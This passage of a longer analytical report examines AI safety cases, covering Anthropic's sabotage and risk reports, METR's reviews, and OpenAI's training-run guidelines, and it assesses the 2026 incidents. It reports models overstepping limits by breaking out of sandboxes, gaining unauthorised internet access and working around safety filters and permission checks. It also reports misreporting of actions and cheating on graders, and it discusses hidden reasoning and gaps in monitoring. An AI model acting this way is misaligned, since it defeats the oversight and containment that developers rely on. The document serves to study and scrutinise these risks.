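The general claims are more reassuring about harm that would take a long and careful plan than about harm from a single action. Anthropic therefore assessed each pathway separately, asking how much protection came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the chance of detecting and stopping it, and anything particular to that pathway. This approach combines arguments from inability, trustworthiness and control, three of the four kinds that Clymer and colleagues described. Bowman found that none of the three was adequate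 alone for current models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists three protections against sabotage of government decisions: the model's apparent lack of motive (moderate), governments' cautious use of AI (moderate) and monitoring (weak). It then rates the overall risk very low, but there is no rule for combining the three ratings. If each moderate protection stops nine attempts in ten, the weak one stops half, and all three work independently, one attempt in 200 succeeds. If they instead stop three quarters and one quarter, about one in 21 succeeds. Both sets of figures fit the words "moderate" and "weak", and the protections might well fail together.

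Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on a probability for Opus 4, so they described the risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". They were least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets, the pathway they also considered furthest removed from catastrophe. Leaking secrets is no longer among the eight main pathways in the company's February 2026 report.

### What METR found weak

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR had three significant disagreements with the argument but did not think any of them changed the result.

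The most interesting criticism concerns the claim that Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR pointed out that hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task. A model could have learned never to mention the goal, much as a person can avoid a subject without deciding to each time. Training can teach this habit if it penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

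The same doubt applies to tests of the model's goals. If the model can also recognise a test without reasoning in writing, written reasoning with no mention of a test doesn't show that the model believed the situation was real. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out this possibility.

METR's other significant complaint was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that two of the pathways, targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data, would require complicated actions. METR thought current systems could conceivably manage them if a company took no precautions.

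One smaller problem was Anthropic's use of models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Auditors had found the faults in these models, but METR considered the faults so broad and easy to trigger that finding them was little evidence that auditors could find subtle ones. METR also took seriously the possibility that training had taught Opus 4 to cheat discreetly. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught, which could reward a model for cheating in ways nobody notices.

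The review improved the report. An earlier version listed six significant and 17 minor issues, compared with three and nine in the published one, although a few of the final issues were new. But METR relied mostly on information that Anthropic supplied. It couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers.

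METR gave two reasons for not being more worried: its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. Each new model weakens the second reason and may weaken the first. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a report of finding none would be stronger evidence.

### Sixteen people and a tick box

In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which again rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, covered the company's models as a whole and included risks other than sabotage. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk from help with known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from help with new types "low", with substantial uncertainty.

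If AI automated enough research, technology, including AI itself, could advance faster than people could handle. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understood that field best. Most of its tests in this area had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

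METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects mainly to the answer options in the survey of 16 employees. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 percent, which is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in a number.

Five employees originally gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure. The procedure was still one-sided, because nobody would have followed up with any of the other eleven who had misread the question in the opposite direction.

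Employees could also tell from the survey's wording what it was for. Its title named the capability level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people towards low answers. It was also sceptical that employees can judge such things accurately, because programmers in its own trial of AI's effect on productivity had overestimated how much AI helped them. Errors of this sort might make a model look more capable than it is.

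Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, while METR thought AI could accelerate research dramatically well before that. If AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people chose only the overall direction, progress might be much faster even though the model had replaced nobody completely. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, but was therefore uncertain whether this was enough to call the risk low. Anthropic had also more or less assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, and METR wanted an explicit argument for this.

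METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field after months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic originally gave.

Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but it had not shown that it was. This matters because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before months of uneventful public use can show that the release was harmless. If the model had been dangerous, people would have found out through public use.

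METR sent Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April 2026. The original assesses the report as it stood, and the updated version assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

| | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the participants" thought the model met the threshold | Significant issue: one person never directly answered | Dropped, because METR expected a correction |
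| The report left out that the software improvements in the question were only "modest" | Minor issue | Dropped, because METR expected a correction |
| The survey's design and the gaps in the argument | Significant issues | Unchanged |
| Is the risk very low? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Anthropic's evidence show this? | No | No |

METR recommends reading the original version. The corrections made Anthropic's description of its survey more accurate, but they could not make the survey itself more informative. Anthropic removed nothing in this case, though it could have vetoed publication of either version. METR wants to replace that veto with a narrower right to remove sensitive details.

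By June, Anthropic was basing its conclusion about Mythos 5 on two other findings. Its staff had used the model extensively and thought it was nowhere near able to replace them, and the company's measures of progress showed no dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR tested an early copy on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

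### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published a rating for misalignment with most of its major models since the pilot report. The sequence is confusing because one document contained a mistake.

| Date | Main models | Rating | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | First rating |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The report covers the company's models as a whole |
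| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A large jump in ability, but no general release |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | General release of Fable 5 adds two pathways |
| August 2026 | All models, including one kept for internal use | Low | Incidents in hacking tests |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low | Same reason |

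Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published on 9 June, rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed section. The company corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The rating actually rose on 14 August, in Anthropic's next full risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the new rating and refers to the August report.

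This change applies only to misalignment. The September card also calls the risk from automated AI research "low", but it presents that rating as unchanged and does not link it to the incidents.

Anthropic's risk ratings don't all cover quite the same danger. In February, Anthropic counted a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Mythos Preview, excludes "honest mistakes", and so does the August report. Because of this change, the "very low" ratings in February and April don't by themselves show that the risk barely changed.

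The August report has a more formal structure than the earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In symbols, the total risk is

R = P₁H₁U₁ + P₂H₂U₂ + P₃H₃U₃

where P is the probability that each kind occurs, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz accepts the equation but sees no way to measure what goes into it. Much also depends on the claim that the models are bad at acting covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false.

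Anthropic's argument still put the total at very low, but the company chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. Although this seems sensible, readers can't tell from the new rating which of the nine quantities Anthropic had got wrong.

### Whether one model's record supports the next

The reports also rely on an argument from continuity, which is that the clean record of earlier models is evidence about a new one. For Opus 4.6 it became the first of four main claims. As METR (2026) summarised it, any model that Anthropic trained by its standard methods in the near future was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. The reasoning has four steps:

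1. Earlier models were too bad at hiding things to conceal such goals through a huge amount of use.
2. If they had had such goals, somebody would therefore have noticed signs of them.
3. Nobody did, so they probably had no such goals.
4. Anthropic trained the new model in a similar way, so it probably has none either.

An example shows how much depends on the second and fourth steps. Suppose a training method has a 10 percent chance of producing a model with dangerous goals. If people had a 90 percent chance of noticing such goals in the old model, its clean record lowers the chance that it had them to about 1 percent. If they had only a 50 percent chance of noticing, the chance that it had them falls only to about 5 percent. If there is also an even chance that the new model differs from the old one in a way that makes the record irrelevant, the new model's chance of having dangerous goals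 is about 5.5 percent, even with the 90 percent chance of noticing.

Anthropic recognised the problem with the fourth step when it assessed Mythos Preview. The gap in ability between that model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases, so the company gave the argument less weight. Anthropic's research on deliberately misaligned models was also less relevant because it had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.

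In its reports, Anthropic had relied on its models being bad at other things, and Mythos Preview was better at nearly all of them. Anthropic thought the model might be able to do every task on the sabotage pathways if it had enough computing power, could try repeatedly and wasn't monitored. The company could now rely only on the model finding it hard to do these tasks secretly and reliably at the first attempt. In one exercise, Anthropic's pre-release audit also missed a deliberately misaligned model whose bad behaviour didn't occur in the situations the auditors examined, although the company's monitoring of models in use did detect that behaviour.

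Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, which makes the fourth step easier to accept. But Mythos Preview had been available for only two months, and only to selected customers, so there was just a short record to apply to Mythos 5.

The second step assumes that a misaligned model gives people enough chances to notice. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic argued that a model that attacked once would probably attack several times. If it has n good opportunities and an independent probability p of attacking at each, the chance of exactly one attack is

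np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is highest when p = 1/n. With 100 opportunities, that makes the chance of exactly one attack 37 percent. Anthropic pointed out, correctly, that the model is then more likely to attack either never or at least twice. (The formula printed in the report leaves out a "1 −", though the percentages are right.)

However, there is another 37 percent chance that the model never attacks, and only a 26 percent chance that it attacks at least twice. If the model does attack, there is a 58 percent chance that it attacks just once. A model that attacked less often would be even more likely to attack only once, if it attacked at all. Anthropic needed to show that repeated attacks are likely, and the calculation doesn't show that. Repeated attacks would be likely if the model were careless and attacked much more often, but then the argument depends on the model being careless.

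Mistakes also carried over from model to model. After METR raised questions about Opus 4, Anthropic tried to stop penalising models for what they wrote in their reasoning. A technical error then exposed the reasoning to the scoring system in about 8 percent of one stage of Mythos Preview's training, and the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Similar errors affected a small fraction of Mythos 5's training. These errors weaken the evidence that the models can't hide their reasoning, although Anthropic didn't know how much difference they had made.

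In April, Anthropic said it had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think they posed a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

### The incidents of 2026

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests, for which Anthropic had turned off their safeguards against cyberattacks. An outside company's test environment was set up wrongly and gave them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own hacking tests, in which Mythos 5 was intentionally given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions online.

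Anthropic found its three incidents in a retrospective review of 141,006 test runs. According to Mowshowitz, it began the review only after a security failure at OpenAI. He asks how Anthropic can be so confident that it would notice a misaligned model when it hadn't noticed these incidents. US Representative Greg Casar made a similar complaint in a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), which says that the models hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. A follow-up letter from his office says that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these were the only incidents.

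Nothing in these incidents shows that Claude has a hidden, lasting goal, and none came close to a catastrophe. The incidents are consistent with the pilot report's warning that Opus 4 might misbehave in rare situations. Anthropic had also written in April that Mythos Preview sometimes took troubling actions to get around obstacles. The reports' central conclusion, that the models were not about to cause a disaster by sabotage, may have been true throughout.

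The assumption that Anthropic would soon notice serious misbehaviour did much worse. In its April report, the company said that its main monitoring of internal use didn't cover most evaluations, but that it kept records it could search later. That is roughly how the July disclosures came about. Searching records months later can help show what a model has done, but it does little to show that someone would stop the model in time, and several of the pathways depend on that. The gap in monitoring also weakens the second step of the continuity argument, because the fact that nobody noticed misbehaviour is poor evidence about a model's goals if people were not looking closely at the place where it misbehaved.

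The incidents also showed that a model can affect the outside world while it is being tested, in these cases with some of its safeguards deliberately turned off. The reports treat tests mainly as a source of evidence about what a model would do in the world. A safety case that covers a model only from its release day would miss incidents like these.

Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.1 in September. Its monitoring of internal use had found no long-term deception, but it had caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic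 rated low in severity. The August report had relied on the models being bad at acting covertly, but Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Outside scrutiny has not kept up with the reports. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR has meanwhile begun to make its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This lets METR ask questions that a company's own argument leaves out.

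The August report also revealed a problem that reviewers of the sabotage argument had no reason to look for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that stop models from helping with biological weapons were off in these chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February report had listed those filters among its protections when it rated the risk from known types of weapon "very low but not negligible". The rating may still have been right, since the contractors were probably not trying to build weapons. But part of the stated reason for it was false for all those chats, and readers of the February report could not have known that at the time.

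## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Claude's unauthorised actions in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, and OpenAI had similar trouble with models it was still testing or training. It responded by asking for the safety argument before its staff start or continue a training run, rather than when the model is ready for release. OpenAI published guidelines for these arguments in September 2026 and said in November that it had introduced safety cases, but it does not appear to have published any.

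### Why the question moved to training

A developer that worries mainly about what the public will do with a model can leave its safety case until shortly before release. OpenAI's rules worked roughly this way. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needed safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the Critical level also needed them during development. Buhl and colleagues had already written in 2024 that developers should explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, but most draft safety cases that followed were about finished models.

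A model may do a great deal before it is finished. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a huge number of tasks and a grader scores each attempt. When the tasks involve running programs, the model acts on real computers long before anyone decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods, then in limited use by OpenAI's staff, misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but the exercise's public instructions were to post them on an open website. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox (the closed-off environment it was running in) and posted the results on the website. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people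 had already used the method in their own entries.

Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, so the sandbox's good record depended partly on their lack of persistence, which nobody could have learned from the record alone.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the model didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays, and tests built from known failures can't show much about new kinds of failure. OpenAI likewise concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

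The same month, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI traced the attack to several of its own models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some of their refusals reduced, and they got online and searched for data that would raise their scores. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to descriptions of the models as "rogue", because they were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them with a faulty measure of success. Her description seems right, but it doesn't make the problem easier for a developer, which has many such tasks and can't expect to get every measure right.

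OpenAI had also failed to rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it collected evidence from smaller runs. It said it would now require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

A month later, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the network's settings. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model used this access to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI published the guidelines on 28 September, during the halt.

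Governments have started to ask for something similar. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says these include a structured risk assessment before each training run, and that a run should start or resume only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

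### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

A safety case for a training run is partly a prediction, because the developer can't yet test the finished model as it could before a release. It has only earlier models, smaller runs and, once the run is under way, checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through.

This makes some of the usual arguments harder to use. A developer can't easily argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, because the run is meant to make it more capable. It also can't rely much on the model's good character, since training may change that too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company relies most on sandboxing and monitoring while a model is in training, and that the model's alignment becomes more important as employees and then the public start to use it. A model has to pass a safety review before it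 moves to the next stage.

A safety case for training is mostly what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. But a training run can produce a model that is better at finding ways out of its environment than any model the developer has tested its controls against. OpenAI partly addresses this by continuing to test during the run. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their environments or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. In the guidelines, it recommends using checkpoints from current training runs for these tests, after a separate analysis of whether the tests themselves are safe.

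### The argument in the guidelines

OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines have sections on technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover internal use or public release.

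The section on technical safeguards contains most of the argument. As IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) summarises it, the safeguards should ensure that the model doesn't try to do anything misaligned, that it would find it hard to get out if it did try, and that monitors would catch it before it did harm. In symbols, for a run with N attempts at tasks,

expected uncaught escapes = N × P(tries) × P(gets out | tries) × P(not caught in time | gets out)

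OpenAI doesn't present its guidelines as a formula, but this one shows how much evidence a developer would need. Suppose that a run contains 10 million attempts. The model tries to get past a restriction in one attempt out of 10,000, the sandbox stops 999 tries out of 1,000, and the monitors catch 95 percent of the rest in time. These invented figures sound excellent, and they give

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 0.05

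or about one uncaught escape for every 20 runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do once it was out, so a full safety case would also need an argument about the damage.

The guidelines describe work that would support each of the claims. To make the model less likely to try, the developer uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for training tasks that reward cheating, and repairs or removes those tasks. It tunes the graders to penalise exploits, and keeps the model's written reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. It also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets a rate at which this would block the run.

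For containment, the developer secures the sandbox, the computers that host it, and every service the model could reach during training, and has red teams attack all of them. For monitoring, it builds a system that misses as little misbehaviour as possible. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, specifies that this means known types of misbehaviour.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one is estimated given the failures before it. Training makes this difficult because it reinforces whatever raises the model's score. If an escape does this and the grader doesn't notice how, the model may use the same gap again, say 200 times before the run ends. Suppose the monitors have an independent 95 percent chance of catching each escape, and the developer pauses the run the first time they do. The monitors will miss an average of about 0.05 escapes before the pause.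 But suppose instead that they have a 95 percent chance of being able to detect this kind of escape, and a 5 percent chance of missing all 200. The average is then 10.

An outside review of OpenAI's monitoring suggests that blind spots of this sort are a realistic worry. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the system at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, though the reviewers haven't verified the fixes. Because of these weaknesses, a safety case that relied on the system as it stood in July would have claimed too much.

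OpenAI doesn't say that its guidelines amount to a full safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A more capable model may behave in ways that nobody saw in the previous one, so evidence from the previous one may no longer apply. The model that spent an hour getting out of its sandbox is a good example. This is an honest reason for doubt, but it applies most to the largest runs, where OpenAI most needs a safety case.

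### Dissents, vetoes and pauses

Once the training team has written its case, another team member writes a dissent. According to 卜, this person looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run.

The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI suggests that their performance reviews should reflect this. The case goes to internal overseers such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.

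The dissent is a smaller version of the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues wanted outsiders to write in 2024. It should counter some of the pressure on a team to find its own run safe. But the dissenter works for the same company, so the dissent's value depends on how the company treats people who write inconvenient ones. Similarly, a veto is useful only if the person holding it is willing to stop an expensive run. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn, argues that specific rules aren't enough without a change of culture (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

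OpenAI describes two kinds of pause. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should stop automatically. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing every affected run. Under the second rule, training may continue only while the safety case holds, so a false claim in the case is grounds for stopping even if nothing bad has happened.

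It is less clear that people can act quickly enough. Under the system OpenAI described in August, alerts were meant to go out within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The process could therefore take an hour, as long as the model in July needed to get out. IT之家 reports that a new control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person still has to give that order.

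The guidelines also cover what happens when the safeguards fail. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what agents did. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model, so that it can undo the effects. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or rerunning the model from an earlier point. Employees receive regular updates and can ask for the raw records. OpenAI tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes the findings when the investigation is over.

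By Buhl and colleagues' definition, a list of good practices is a safety case only if someone explains why the practices are enough. Only some of the guidelines meet that test.

| Element | Argument or checklist? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, containment, monitoring | Argument | They support the claims that the model won't try, won't get out and won't go unnoticed |
| Written dissent | Argument | It supplies defeaters, and the team has to answer them |
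| Pausing when the case no longer holds | Argument | It ties the run to the claims that justify it |
| Residual risk | Argument, if someone judges the total | It is what remains for the leaders to accept or reject |
| Vetoes, accountability, audits | Checklist | They determine who decides, and leave open whether the run is safe |
| Secure records, tracing later uses | Checklist | They limit the damage after the argument has failed |
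| Investigation of incidents | Checklist | The findings could become evidence for the next case |

A company could do everything marked "checklist" and still have a dangerous training run, though completing those items makes it more likely that someone will notice a bad argument.

Mowshowitz worries about the requirement for "residual risk completeness", which presumably means that the team should account for all the risks that remain despite its safeguards. He objects to the habit of listing risks, because a list can include only what somebody has thought of. The objection is strongest for monitoring, which OpenAI designs around known types of misbehaviour. It is weaker for containment, because a sandbox with no internet connection also blocks plans that nobody imagined, although its builders can still overlook a way out, as they did in September.

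Mowshowitz would also count an attempt as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. The US agencies' practices partly do this, with a separate "near-miss" category for events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. Recording attempts would also help the argument, since a developer that counts only successful escapes can't estimate how often its models try. Mowshowitz thinks that following all of the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

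### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that was not involved in the September halt. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs by itself, but it did worse on alignment tests. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it went beyond what they had authorised, sometimes by using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

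A bad result in such tests is harder to dismiss than a good one, and in this case OpenAI acted on a bad result. It probably didn't lose much by doing so, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and OpenAI planned to use the same base model (the version before this round of reinforcement learning) for later models.

The episode is less reassuring for safety cases about training. The first claim in such a case is that the training won't make the model misbehave, but this training produced a model more deceptive than the one before it. OpenAI discovered this by testing the resulting model. Jain said the company would look for the cause and reward the right behaviour in future runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Until OpenAI knows the cause, a safety case for the next run has to explain why the same thing won't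 happen again.

### What the outside assessors may see

On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations to begin what it calls embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases.

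| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour | Four months; prior approval for substantive talks with most staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, isn't settled |
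| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documentation | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What models' internals reveal during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment is the closest to a safety case. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that its team of six will test:

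1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The first claim resembles Anthropic's 2024 sketch about what training rewards. The second and third depend on finding no bad behaviour, so the evidence for them is much weaker if the fourth is false.

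Much also depends on what Apollo counts as subversion. The model OpenAI described in July worked around a security check during a task and openly told the user what it was doing. If this counts, the third claim is already false for that model. If only covert action counts, all four claims could be true of a model that keeps breaking out of its sandbox to get a better score. Apollo's work could therefore succeed and still leave the kind of behaviour behind the 2026 incidents mostly unexamined. METR's assessment should cover more of that behaviour, but only for one run.

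### Objections to the terms

Several researchers said these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. She thought interviews mattered because employees help outsiders find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation.

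The former employees' objections carry particular weight because they saw the process from inside. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. All three saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and said the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, the first author of the 2024 draft on scheming, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them much more, and says nobody at the company could explain why.

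OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says its rules balance access against security and confidentiality, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, because an outsider with full access could take secrets to a competitor. But that concern explains limits on what assessors may take away or publish better than it explains limits on whom they may talk to.

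Besides more access, assessors need time and reliable tools, because a large training run would produce a great deal of material. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

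The most important gap may be that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as Mowshowitz observes. Nobody from outside will therefore establish whether dissenters write frank dissents, whether leaders ever use their vetoes, or whether runs stop when alerts go unanswered.

### Whether anyone can read a finished case

In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced. Transluce is to receive safety case documentation, which implies that some exists inside OpenAI. But as of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any training run. The nearest public equivalents are Anthropic's risk reports, which mainly cover models that already exist.

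Seven weeks before that statement, OpenAI had called safety cases something to aspire to. Without reading one, outsiders can't tell whether the company made quick progress or now uses the term for the less demanding documentation it described in September.

A company has good reason to keep parts of such a document secret, because describing how it contains its models would help anyone trying to defeat the containment. It could still publish the claims, the dissent and the training team's reply, with the technical details removed. The terms for Apollo's reports are one example of how to do this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company but had agreed to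 publish only a broad summary, and couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

Under the guidelines, the public is to see the findings of an investigation after a serious incident, but the earlier safety case for the training run goes only to OpenAI's leaders, internal overseers and auditors.

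## What safety engineers find wrong with the AI drafts

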